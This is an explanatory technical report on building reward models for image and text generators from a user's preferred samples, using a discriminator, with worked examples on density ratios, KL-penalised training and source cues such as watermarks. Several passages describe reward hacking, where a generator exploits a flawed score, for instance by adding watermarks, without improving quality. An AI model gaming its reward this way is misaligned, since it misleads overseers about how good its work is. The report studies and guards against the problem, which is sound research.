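# Training a reward model from preferred samples instead of preference labels

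## Reward models, preference labels and the idea of a preferred set

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes an output from another model, called the generator, and returns a number meant to measure how good that output is. The output might be an image or a paragraph of text. Developers use the number to pick the best of several outputs or to train the generator to produce outputs that score higher.

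Reward models exist because most of what people want from a generator, such as a picture that is attractive and fits its caption, can't be written as a formula. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe reward modelling as converting such loosely stated goals into a statistical model. They also warn that if hand-written rules miss something, training can produce behaviour that scores well but fails at the task, which is known as reward hacking.

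Developers usually train a reward model on people's choices between outputs, and they need a very large number of these choices. In the alternative this report covers, a user supplies a set of samples they like, and a classifier trained on that set provides the score.

### Learning a score from comparisons

A preference label is a human judgement that one of two outputs for the same prompt (the instruction given to the generator) is better. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) observe in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* that most users can choose the better of two answers more easily than they can write a good one.

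To turn choices into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every output $y$ for a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring $y^+$ to $y^-$ depends only on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The reward model is a neural network $r_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and training looks for the parameters that make the recorded choices in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ as probable as possible. That means minimising the Bradley-Terry loss:

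$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-)\big)\Big]$$

A pair contributes 0.13 to the loss if the network scores the chosen output 2 points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below. A pair that the network ranks in the wrong order therefore affects training more than one it ranks correctly. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding a constant to every score for one prompt doesn't change it. This means that a Bradley-Terry score has no natural zero, and the loss alone does not determine how an output for one prompt compares with an output for another.

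In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a well-known reward model for images with this same loss. Their annotators ranked four to nine images per prompt, and each ranking was split into pairs, so nine images without ties gave 36 pairs. The reward model was BLIP, which had already been trained on images and text, with a small network added to output the score.

### What developers do with the score

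The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling. The developer draws N outputs for a prompt, scores them with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. The generator is unchanged, but each answer takes N times as much compute to produce.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a generator to reproduce given examples. If a reward model is available, the examples can be the generator's own top-scoring outputs. Sun and van der Schaar describe this as building best-of-N selection into the generator, so that a single sample comes close to the best of many.

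Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the generator on pairs. It raises the probability of the better output relative to the worse one, and it measures both changes against a frozen copy of the generator, the reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

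Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the generator under training gives to output $y$, and $\beta$ is a constant that scales the comparison with the reference. The method was designed to work directly from human labels, without a reward model. A developer who has a reward model can also use it to make the pairs, taking the highest-scoring output for a prompt as the better one and the lowest-scoring as the worse.

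In reinforcement learning the generator produces outputs, receives their scores and shifts towards whatever scored well. The generator then goes by the name of policy. Unchecked, this process drifts towards odd outputs that happen to score highly, so developers subtract a KL penalty and maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

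where the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over outputs has moved from that of the reference, and $\beta$ is now the weight of the penalty. The long-standing algorithm for this, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without the second network. For each prompt it draws a group of outputs and rates each one by how far its reward lies above or below the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation.

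Best-of-N, DPO pairs and GRPO all rely on comparisons between outputs for the same prompt, so they don't need a Bradley-Terry score to have a fixed zero.

### The price of the labels

*Fake it till You Make it* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) introduced GAN-RM, a method for training reward models for image and video generators without preference labels. The paper gives three examples of the labeling it aims to avoid, which involved rather different amounts of work: 137,000 expert comparisons for ImageReward, 798,000 choices for the scorer HPS v2, and 1 million crowdsourced preferences for another scorer, PickScore.

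ImageReward's preference labels cover 136,892 pairs over 8,878 prompts. Xu and colleagues spent two months collecting them through a professional data company. The annotators received written criteria and training, and inspectors checked every annotation. Even so, two annotators agreed on only 65.3% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random choices.

In *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) hired 57 contractors, seven of them quality checkers, and had each labeller rank 300 groups of images as a test. They paid labellers 20 yuan an hour and checkers 25. Most of the 798,090 choices come from 107,515 rankings of four images, each of which counts as six comparisons. Including the test data, people made about 111,500 rankings, which is still a lot of labour but much less than making 798,000 separate decisions.

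PickScore's labels came from volunteers. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, built a free web application where people typed a prompt, saw two images and clicked on the better one. When they wrote the paper, they had gathered 968,965 judgements from 6,394 users, and they trained the published scorer on 583,747 examples. The million that Liu and colleagues cite fits a later release of the dataset. The volunteers were unpaid, but collecting their labels still required running an image-generation service, finding users on social media and banning those who clicked too fast to have looked at the images.

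More effort has since gone into each label. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) collected 1.17 million comparisons for *HPSv3*. Some came from the choices of users of the image service Midjourney, and 9 to 19 annotators judged each of the other pairs. By their measure, average agreement was 76.5%, compared with 59.9% in the HPS v2 data.

Annotators label the outputs of existing generators, and those outputs become dated as generators change. Liu and colleagues object that developers usually collect labels on one generator's outputs, so the reward model fits less well when another generator's outputs look different. Wu and colleagues had already raised this problem with earlier datasets, which consisted mainly of images from Stable Diffusion and its variants. Two years later, Ma and colleagues raised it with the HPS v2 dataset, which covered generators only up to Stable Diffusion 2.0.

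PickScore predicted the human choice 79.8% of the time on the HPS v2 test set and 65.6% of the time on the newer HPSv3 test set. The newer set also has different prompts and includes real photographs. HPSv3's own scorer, trained on data of the newer kind, fell too, from 85.4% to 76.9%. Some of PickScore's 14-point drop must therefore come from the test, and these figures do not show how much comes from the mismatch with unfamiliar generators.

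The same problem can arise with a single generator. People label its outputs, developers train it on the resulting reward, and it then produces outputs unlike the labelled ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the reward-model generalisation gap as the loss of predictive quality between the labelled outputs and the new ones. It treats reward hacking as one consequence of this gap, in which optimisation moves into regions where the preference data hardly constrain the score.

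### A set of liked samples

Instead of comparing outputs, a user collects a few hundred samples that they like, called the preferred set. A developer trains a classifier, the discriminator, to tell these samples apart from ordinary outputs of the generator, the model that the developer wants to improve. The reward for a new output is the discriminator's confidence that it belongs with the preferred set. Liu and colleagues, who call the preferred set Preference Proxy Data, used 500 images in their main experiment on image quality. After a round of training, the developer can draw new outputs from the generator and train the discriminator again, which requires only computing time.

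A preference label records which of two outputs for the same prompt is better. Because the outputs share a prompt, their subject is roughly constant, and the label reflects other differences, such as composition, accuracy or a malformed hand. A preferred set is unpaired. It may contain a photograph of a harbour while the generator's outputs include a picture of a dog, so the classifier has to learn the user's taste from overall differences between the two groups. Training treats all members of the preferred set as equally good and all the generator's outputs as worse, although no human has judged those outputs and some of them will not be worse.

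A reward model used for best-of-N and similar purposes only has to put outputs in the right order. Sun and van der Schaar report that a plain binary classifier, with preferred answers as positives and rejected answers as negatives, can do this as well as the Bradley-Terry loss, and often better when the labels are noisy. But people had rejected the negatives in that setting, whereas the negatives for a preferred set are whatever the generator made. The classifier may therefore learn differences between the two groups that have nothing to do with quality.

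One advantage of a preferred set is that it consists entirely of examples better than the generator's best outputs. Comparisons among those outputs show which of them is better but contain no such examples. Ma and colleagues considered this a defect of earlier datasets and added 57,759 high-quality photographs to mark an upper bound.

A preferred set can also represent one person's taste. When Kirstain and colleagues had their own friends and colleagues guess which image the writer of a prompt had picked, the guesses scored 68.0% on a measure where random answers get 56.8%. People are evidently poor judges of what someone else wanted. A user who chooses the samples doesn't need anyone else to guess, although a few hundred samples may still leave out much of what that user cares about.

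The usual argument for preference labels, however, which Sun and van der Schaar also make, is that they cost less to collect than good examples, which people have to produce. How far this holds depends on whether samples people like already exist. It is true of chatbot answers, which somebody would have to write, but much less true of images, because collections of admired work already exist and the user only has to select from them.

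### Where the idea came from

Discriminators are older than reward models for image generators. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator turns random noise into images and a discriminator learns to distinguish these images from real ones. The two are trained against each other, and the discriminator's purpose is to train the generator.

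In 2016, Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon applied the scheme to behaviour with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). Their discriminator separates an expert's actions from a learner's, and its output serves as the reward for reinforcement learning, so the learner earns reward for actions that the discriminator cannot distinguish from the expert's. Yu and colleagues trace a parallel line of work from the same year, when Chelsea Finn and colleagues showed that a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning, which recovers a reward function from expert behaviour, is equivalent to training a GAN with a specially structured discriminator.

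Positive-unlabelled (PU) reward learning followed in 2019. It treats the learner's behaviour as an unlabelled mix of good and bad, instead of assuming that all of it is bad. In 2024 Sun and van der Schaar applied adversarial imitation to language models, using written demonstrations in place of the expert's actions.

In GAN-RM (June 2025), Liu and colleagues built their discriminator on CLIP, a broadly pretrained vision model, so that a few hundred samples might be enough to train it. They also kept the discriminator as a standalone scorer and used it for best-of-N selection, SFT and making DPO pairs.

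## What the discriminator's score measures

The discriminator's training labels record where each sample came from, not how good it is. Its score, a number between 0 and 1, can therefore replace a human judgement only if the preferred samples differ from the generator's outputs mainly in quality.

Suppose every output is either good or bad. The preferred set is 90% good, because the user let in a few poor samples, and the generator's outputs are 40% good. The developer trains the discriminator on equal numbers of samples from the preferred set and the generator, without labels showing which samples are good.

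### The optimal discriminator

Write $p(y)$ for the probability of an output $y$ under the preferred set's distribution and $q(y)$ for its probability under the generator's. (For images these are probability densities, and the formulas stay the same.) Training looks for the discriminator $D$ that maximises

$$V(D) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[\log D(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\log\big(1-D(y)\big)\big]$$

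If $D$ is free to take any value at any output, each output poses a separate problem. Its contribution to the total is $p\log D + q\log(1-D)$, whose slope $p/D - q/(1-D)$ is zero at exactly one point:

$$D^*(y) = \frac{p(y)}{p(y)+q(y)}$$

The slope falls as $D$ rises, so this point is a maximum. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) proved this for the original GAN.

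Counting gives the same answer. Of 100 preferred samples and 100 generated ones, 130 are good, and 90 of those are preferred, so a good output scores 90/130, or 0.692. Of the 70 bad samples, 10 are preferred, so a bad output scores 10/70, or 0.143.

The log-odds of the discriminator have a simpler form:

$$\log\frac{D^*(y)}{1-D^*(y)} = \log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The density ratio $p/q$ is 2.25 for good outputs and 1/6 for bad ones, so the log-odds are 0.811 and −1.792. A neural network discriminator computes the log-odds as the input to its final sigmoid. If the developer trains on unequal numbers of samples from $p$ and $q$, every log-odds value shifts by the same constant.

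The score therefore measures how an output's frequency in the preferred set compares with its frequency in the generator's outputs, not how typical the output is of the preferred set. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) points out that $p$ can't be recovered from a trained GAN without the generator's density, which is usually unavailable. The score also changes with the generator. Against a generator that is 80% good, the log-odds of a good output would be 0.118 instead of 0.811, even with the same output and user taste.

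In practice, a discriminator can't assign an arbitrary score to each output. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) introduced PARED, a method for text that reduces each response to eight numbers: ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, five topic proportions and length. The best discriminator on these features recovers their density ratio, so two responses with the same eight numbers get the same score. PARED's actual discriminator is simpler, a logistic model on the features, their squares and their pairwise products. The paper shows that this model can't learn to tell the two groups apart once the averages of these quantities match, however much the groups differ otherwise.

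### The assumption that replaces the labels

A developer who uses this score as a reward assumes that people prefer outputs in the order of their density ratio:

$$y_1 \succ y_2 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{p(y_1\mid x)}{q(y_1\mid x)} > \frac{p(y_2\mid x)}{q(y_2\mid x)}$$

Training doesn't test this. It holds in the example because 2.25 is more than 1/6, and it would hold for any preferred set with a larger share of good outputs than the generator produces, even if the set included some bad ones.

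It also holds if the user builds the set by keeping each of the generator's own outputs with a probability that rises with its quality. Then $p$ is proportional to $q$ times that probability, so the ratio $p/q$ ranks outputs exactly by quality. A user would get the 90% set by keeping good outputs 13.5 times as often as bad ones.

Under a stricter condition, the score also measures how much better one output is than another. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of choice in which a person weighs reward against a penalty for departing from a default behaviour. If the generator is the default and the preferred set follows this model, $p$ is proportional to $q\,e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the person's reward and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. The log-odds are then $r/\beta$ plus a constant.

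But users rarely build preferred sets this way. They usually take samples from another source, so the ratio reflects every difference between the two sources, including source cues, which reveal where a sample came from but have nothing to do with its quality. In *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*, Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) trained discriminators to separate real photographs from generated images and used the log-odds as the reward. Of the four designs they compared, the one trained from scratch gave the worst results, even though it classified 95% of validation images correctly.

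The assumption can also fail when there are no source cues, because the ratio is higher for whatever the generator makes too rarely. Suppose a user likes watercolours but prefers photographic images, and the preferred set contains 30% photographic images and 10% watercolours. If the generator produces 30% photographic images but only 2% watercolours, the ratio is 1 for photographic images and 5 for watercolours, so the discriminator ranks watercolours above the photographic images the user prefers.

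The score is also hard to interpret for outputs unlike either group. The proof by Goodfellow and colleagues leaves $D$ undefined where $p$ and $q$ are both zero, and an output better than anything in the preferred set may well fall there. Its score would depend on how the network extrapolates. If the two groups don't overlap, the optimal discriminator gives every generator output a score of zero, so it can't rank them. Any useful ranking then comes from the network's limits, such as features that make some generated images look closer to the preferred ones.

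There is some evidence that the ratio can match human taste. Beltran-Velez and colleagues trained four image generators on their log-odds reward, and all four improved on ImageReward, PickScore, HPS v2 and an aesthetics scorer, none of which was used in training. However, these scorers are only a proxy for people, and the target was realism, where the ratio is more likely to match human preference than on matters of personal taste.

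### Where reinforcement learning leads

With the original generator $q$ as the reference, the policy that maximises the KL-penalised reward has a closed form. Define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{q(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

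The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is largest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this proof prompt by prompt. With the log-odds as the reward, the result becomes

$$\pi^*(y) \propto q(y)\left(\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At $\beta=1$ the $q$'s cancel and the policy reproduces the preferred distribution, so 90% of its outputs are good. At $\beta=0.5$ the policy is proportional to $p^2/q$, which is 2.025 for good outputs and 0.017 for bad ones, so 99.2% of its outputs are good, above the preferred distribution's 90%. At $\beta=2$ the share is 71.0%.

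The exponent magnifies every difference between the two groups. In the example they differ only in quality, so overshooting looks harmless, but real samples differ in other ways too. If 60% of the preferred images and 40% of the generated ones have warm lighting, the policy produces warm lighting 60% of the time at $\beta=1$ and 77% of the time at $\beta=0.5$, whether or not the user cares about lighting.

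Beltran-Velez and colleagues tried values of $1/\beta$ from 1 to 40. The distance between generated and real images shrank until $1/\beta$ reached 5 to 10, then grew. At 20 the policy covered less of the variety in the real images, and by 40 it had collapsed. The best value was well above the theoretical value of 1, and they explain that stronger rewards often help optimisation in practice. They also smoothed the discriminator to keep training stable at high values, so its output was no longer a plain estimate of the log density ratio.

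### Why the form of the reward matters

Developers turn $D$ into a reward in several ways. Beltran-Velez and colleagues use the log-odds, PARED uses $\log D$, and the original GAIL reward is $-\log(1-D)$ when expert samples count as positives. In GAN-RM, Liu and colleagues use $D$ itself. In the example they compare as follows:

| Reward | Good output | Bad output | Gap | Good share after training at $\beta=1$ |
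|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0.811 | −1.792 | 2.603 | 90.0% |
| $\log D$ | −0.368 | −1.946 | 1.578 | 76.4% |
| $-\log(1-D)$ | 1.179 | 0.154 | 1.025 | 65.0% |
| $D$ | 0.692 | 0.143 | 0.549 | 53.6% |

Each of these rewards rises with $D$, so they all rank outputs identically and best-of-N picks the same winner with any of them. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gaps. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on reward hacking in image generators, writes the optimal policy in a form that makes this clear:

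$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{q(y_1)}{q(y_2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

The generator's odds of producing a good output start at 2 to 3, or 40%. The log-odds reward multiplies these odds by 13.5, which raises them to 9 to 1 and matches the preferred set, where 90% of outputs are good. The $\log D$ reward multiplies them by only 4.85. With $-\log(1-D)$, the optimal policy is an even mixture of $p$ and $q$, so 65% of its outputs are good.

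A smaller $\beta$ can make up for a smaller gap. In the example, $\log D$ also reaches 90% if $\beta$ is about 0.61. But with more than two kinds of output, there is generally no single $\beta$ that makes $\log D$ equivalent to the log-odds, because the curves have different shapes. Raising $D$ from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 2.40 to the log-odds and 2.30 to $-\log(1-D)$, but only 0.10 to $\log D$. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 adds 2.30 to $\log D$ and only 0.10 to $-\log(1-D)$. So $\log D$ mostly penalizes outputs that clearly don't belong in the preferred set, while $-\log(1-D)$ mostly rewards the outputs that fit it best.

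The balance of the training data also affects $\log D$. With three generator outputs for every preferred sample, the example would end at 84.4% good instead of 76.4%. The log-odds, however, only shift by a constant, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

The usual argument for $\log D$ comes from GANs. Goodfellow and colleagues found that an untrained generator learns slowly from $\log(1-D)$, because the discriminator rejects its samples so confidently that the gradient is nearly zero. Maximising $\log D$ leads to the same end point with stronger gradients. Wiliński and colleagues warn that this argument doesn't apply to their method. It concerns gradients that flow from the discriminator into the generator, whereas their reinforcement learning uses only the score.

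The percentages above apply only to the objective without GRPO's rescaling, which divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. With this rescaling, all four rewards in the table would give the same training signal for a group with only two distinct scores. Their signals would still differ for a group with three or more.

### The ceiling and the fading signal

At $\beta=1$ with the log-odds reward, the policy can do no better than the preferred set, because it copies that set's distribution, including the 10% of samples that are bad. We would expect this result, since Sun and van der Schaar describe imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning as ways of matching an expert's distribution of behaviour.

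A developer can exceed the ceiling by keeping the discriminator fixed and lowering $\beta$, or by using best-of-N. With five draws from the original generator, at least one is good 92.2% of the time, and the discriminator picks it. Either method helps only to the extent that the ratio tracks quality. In the example, the policy trained at $\beta=0.5$ has an average log-odds score of 0.790, higher than the preferred set's 0.551. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025), which introduced the image method Adv-GRPO, treats generated images outscoring the reference images as a sign of possible reward hacking and retrains the discriminator when this happens.

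Refitting the discriminator on the policy's newest outputs replaces $q$ in the ratio with the current policy. Once the policy is 80% good, the log-odds are 0.118 for good outputs and −0.693 for bad ones, and the gap shrinks from 2.603 to 0.811. At 90%, the policy's outputs match the preferred set, so $D$ is one half everywhere and the reward no longer distinguishes good from bad. If the policy somehow reached 95%, bad outputs would be more common in the preferred set than in its own outputs, and the discriminator would rank them above good ones.

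*Calibrating Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) describes how a GAN's discriminator loses its information about relative quality as the generator converges. The discriminator is therefore useless for scoring by the end of training, and a developer who wants a scorer should keep an earlier version. Wiliński and colleagues list this weakening signal among PARED's limitations, although none of the policies whose feature matching they tracked became indistinguishable from the demonstrations.

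Refitting also changes where the KL penalty leads. The average of the refitted log-odds over the policy's own outputs is $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)$, so training pulls the policy towards $p$ while the penalty pulls it back towards the original generator. The two forces balance at

$$\pi(y) \propto p(y)^{\frac{1}{1+\beta}}\,q(y)^{\frac{\beta}{1+\beta}}$$

In the example, this gives 71.0% good outputs at $\beta=1$ and 87.7% at $\beta=0.1$. So with ideal refitting, the policy's share of good outputs doesn't exceed the preferred set's at any positive $\beta$, and falls well below that share when $\beta$ is large.

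### Showing or hiding the prompt

The two groups' prompts may also differ in subject. Suppose 80% of the preferred images show harbours and 20% show dogs, while 20% of the generator's prompts are for harbours and 80% are for dogs. Within each subject, the shares of good images are still 90% and 40%.

If the discriminator receives the prompt $x$ together with the output, its log-odds split into two parts:

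$$\log\frac{p(x,y)}{q(x,y)} = \log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} + \log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}$$

The mismatch in prompts affects only the first part, which adds 1.386 to the log-odds of every harbour and subtracts the same amount from those of every dog. This part is constant for a given prompt, so it cancels when a developer ranks outputs for that prompt. *Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting* (2026) proves a similar result for a scorer that compares candidate outcomes in one context. The constant also cancels in reinforcement learning, as long as the reward is the log-odds.

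With $\log D$, it cancels in the ranking but not in the gap between good and bad, which is 0.811 for harbours and 2.197 for dogs. Training at $\beta=1$ would therefore bring harbours to 60.0% good and dogs to 85.7%. The simplest remedy is to use the same prompts for both groups, as PARED does. Even then, hardly any prompt appears more than once in a few hundred preferred samples, so the discriminator has to generalise across prompts.

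If the discriminator doesn't receive the prompt, an image's subject can affect its score. In the example, a bad image of a harbour scores 0.40 and a good image of a dog scores 0.36. This does no harm if every image for a prompt shows the same subject. But for the prompt "a dog on a quay", some images will show mostly dog and others mostly quay, and a poor image of the quay can outscore a good image of the dog. The discriminator also can't measure whether an image fits its prompt, so an excellent image of a harbour gets a high score even when the user asked for a dog.

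GAN-RM's discriminator takes only the image as input, not the prompt. Liu and colleagues took both the preferred images and the prompts for the generated ones from JourneyDB, which should keep the subjects roughly similar. When they ranked ten images per prompt by the discriminator's score, the higher-ranked images also did better on ImageReward, HPS and PickScore. Leaving out the prompt evidently didn't ruin the ranking in that case, but the experiment didn't test a preferred set that covered a narrower range of subjects than the generator's prompts.

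### What a Bradley-Terry model learns instead

In a Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores reflects how consistently people choose one output over the other. The gap is 2.94 if people pick the good output over the bad one 95% of the time, and 0.41 if they pick it 60% of the time. The discriminator's gap is 2.603 in both cases, because it depends only on the shares of 90% and 40%. This gap would be just as large for a difference people barely notice, if the two groups differed in it by as much.

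The Bradley-Terry score doesn't depend on how often the generator produces each kind of output, as long as the choice model is correct and the comparisons cover every kind. A better generator changes the density ratio but not which of two given outputs people choose. Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, the log-odds have a natural zero, where an output is equally common in both groups.

A developer might try to get preference data cheaply by pairing each preferred sample with a generator output for the same prompt and labelling the preferred sample as the winner. Wiliński and colleagues show that a flexible model trained on such pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss still orders outputs by their log density ratio. Given two outputs, one from each group, the probability that $y_1$ is the preferred sample is

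$$\frac{p(y_1)\,q(y_2)}{p(y_1)\,q(y_2)+p(y_2)\,q(y_1)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p(y_1)}{q(y_1)} - \log\frac{p(y_2)}{q(y_2)}\right)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the log density ratio as the score. In the example, 54% of the pairs contain a good preferred sample and a bad generator output. In another 4%, the preferred sample is bad and the generator output is good, so the label is wrong. In the remaining 42%, both outputs are good or both are bad, and the label gives no information about quality. Among the pairs that do differ in quality, the good output is labelled as preferred 93.1% of the time, which again gives a gap of 2.603. Like the discriminator, the model has learned which output came from the preferred set.

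In theory, DPO on the same pairs has the same target. It expresses the score through the policy's own probabilities. If the reference is the generator that supplied the losing outputs, DPO's optimum is the policy $q(p/q)^{1/\beta}$, which reinforcement learning also reaches with the log-odds as the reward. According to Wiliński and colleagues, the practical difference is that DPO works on the raw text, while PARED's score uses only the features its designer chose. This makes PARED's score easier to inspect, but the score misses anything those features leave out.

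## Assembling the preferred set

The discriminator's score compares the preferred set with the generator's outputs, so the choice of samples determines what the score rewards. Ideally, the two groups differ in the quality the user wants and little else. The preferred set should also cover the full range of outputs the user would accept, use the same prompts as the generator, and overlap with what the generator can produce.

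### How a watermark can take over the score

In the example from the previous section, 90% of the preferred set and 40% of the generator's outputs are good. Suppose the user took the preferred samples from a website that watermarks most of its images, so 95% of the preferred set has a watermark, compared with 5% of the generator's outputs. In both groups the watermark is unrelated to quality, so the two features contribute separately to the log-odds. A watermark adds log(0.95/0.05), or 2.944, and its absence subtracts the same amount.

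| Output | From quality | From watermark | Log-odds | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, marked | 0.811 | 2.944 | 3.755 | 0.977 |
| Bad, marked | −1.792 | 2.944 | 1.153 | 0.760 |
| Good, unmarked | 0.811 | −2.944 | −2.134 | 0.106 |
| Bad, unmarked | −1.792 | −2.944 | −4.736 | 0.009 |

A bad image with a watermark now outranks a good image without one, because the watermark changes the log-odds by 5.889 and quality changes them by 2.603. A policy therefore gains more than twice as much reward from adding a watermark as from turning a bad image into a good one.

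The watermark also makes best-of-N selection less reliable. Picking the best of five outputs gave a good one 92.2% of the time without the watermark and 81.0% with it. With the watermark, picking from 20 outputs instead of five lowered the rate to 69.1%. A larger group is more likely to contain a watermarked image, and 60% of the generator's watermarked images are bad.

The discriminator's accuracy doesn't reveal this. A classifier that used only quality would be right 75% of the time, and one that used only the watermark would be right 95%. Using both doesn't raise accuracy above 95%, because quality never outweighs the watermark.

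Most source cues are harder to spot than a watermark. For text, *Inverse-RLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) gives verb choice and response format as examples. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a story generator against a discriminator that compared its stories with human ones. When the discriminator read the full text, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the generated stories swung widely during training. Training was steadier when another language model first condensed each story into a description of its plot, style and tone, and the discriminator read only that description.

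Whether a feature is a source cue depends on what the user wants. *The Image as Its Own Reward* used one set of anime images and another of science-fiction images to change a generator's style. The anime look was the intended result there, but it would be a source cue for a user who only wanted better-drawn hands.

### Covering the range and matching the prompts

The discriminator penalises traits that are rarer in the preferred set than in the generator's outputs. Suppose 10% of the generator's outputs are black and white, and the user likes them as much as colour images, but only 2 of the 500 preferred images are black and white. Even if the shares of good images are the same for both kinds, a good black-and-white image scores −2.41, which is lower than the −1.69 for a bad colour image. About 50 of the 500 would have to be black and white for this trait to stop affecting the score. So for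 any trait the user doesn't care about, the preferred set should have roughly the same proportions as the generator's outputs.

The way a developer collects the set can also leave gaps. Sun and van der Schaar asked GPT-4 for harmless answers to 42,500 training prompts, but its content filter left them with only 25,600 responses. The prompts without responses were probably the most harmful ones, for which harmless examples would have been especially useful.

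PARED uses the same prompts for both groups. *GLARE* (2026), which trains a language model to forecast social dynamics, also builds the matching into the discriminator's task. For each prompt, the discriminator scores the response that was actually observed alongside several from the current policy, and it learns to rank the observed one first. If exactly one candidate comes from the preferred distribution $p$ and the rest from the generator's distribution $q$, the probability that it is candidate $i$ is

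$$\frac{p(y_i\mid x)/q(y_i\mid x)}{\sum_j p(y_j\mid x)/q(y_j\mid x)}$$

A factor that depends only on the prompt cancels out, so learning which subjects are common in the preferred set doesn't help the discriminator. *GLARE* still cautions against treating the score as a calibrated measure of quality that holds for every policy.

GAN-RM's image experiment matched the groups only loosely, through their shared source, JourneyDB. For video, Liu and colleagues took the preferred clips from a stock-footage library and the prompts from VidProM, a separate collection, so nothing ensured that the clips and prompts covered similar subjects.

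### Staying within the generator's reach

The most impressive samples available don't necessarily make the best preferred set, because the discriminator can't reliably rank the generator's outputs if they don't overlap with the preferred samples. Sun and van der Schaar illustrate this with a diagram in which the generator can move only along one axis, towards better answers, while the expert or stronger model that wrote the examples also differs from it along a second axis. Rewarding movement along the second axis doesn't help, because the generator can't move that way. Real video footage may create this kind of gap, since camera noise and natural motion could let the discriminator identify almost every preferred clip.

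One remedy is to restrict the discriminator's input. Beltran-Velez and colleagues gave theirs only features from a frozen, pretrained vision model. They prove that the ideal policy then makes the smallest change to the generator, measured by KL divergence, that matches the distribution of these features to that of the real images. Differences between generated and real images that these features don't capture remain.

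A user can also guarantee overlap and remove source cues by choosing the set from the generator's own outputs. With the generator in the example, the user would look through 1,125 outputs and keep all 450 good ones and 50 of the 675 bad ones, which gives 500 samples that are 90% good. But the set would contain nothing better than the generator already makes, and sorting 1,125 outputs into kept and rejected is close to the labelling the method is supposed to avoid.

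### What the studies used

| Study | Preferred set | Who or what made it | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, image quality | 500 images | Midjourney | Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL |
| Liu and colleagues, video | 500 clips | Film-makers, through Artgrid | VideoCrafter2 |
| Liu and colleagues, safety | 15,690 safe images | CoProV2 dataset | Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL |
| *The Image as Its Own Reward* | 8 images per prompt | Qwen-Image | Stable Diffusion 3 |
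| Wiliński and colleagues | 4,000 or 500 responses | GPT-5.1 | Qwen2.5-3B |
| Sun and van der Schaar, harmlessness | 25,600 responses | GPT-4 | GPT-2 |
| Sun and van der Schaar, helpfulness | 42,700 responses | GPT-4 | Gemma 2B |
| Damani and colleagues, stories | 25,000 stories | Reddit users | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Damani and colleagues, bug fixes | 22,000 corrected programs | Programmers | Qwen2.5-7B |

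The 4,000 responses for PARED answer 2,000 prompts. Half the prompts test helpfulness and half test harmlessness. GPT-5.1 answered each prompt twice, once for an adult and once for a child, following a different written instruction for each audience. The smaller set has 125 responses for each combination of audience and prompt type. Wiliński and colleagues also built a second set of 4,000 responses, written by DeepSeek-V3.2 for a general adult audience.

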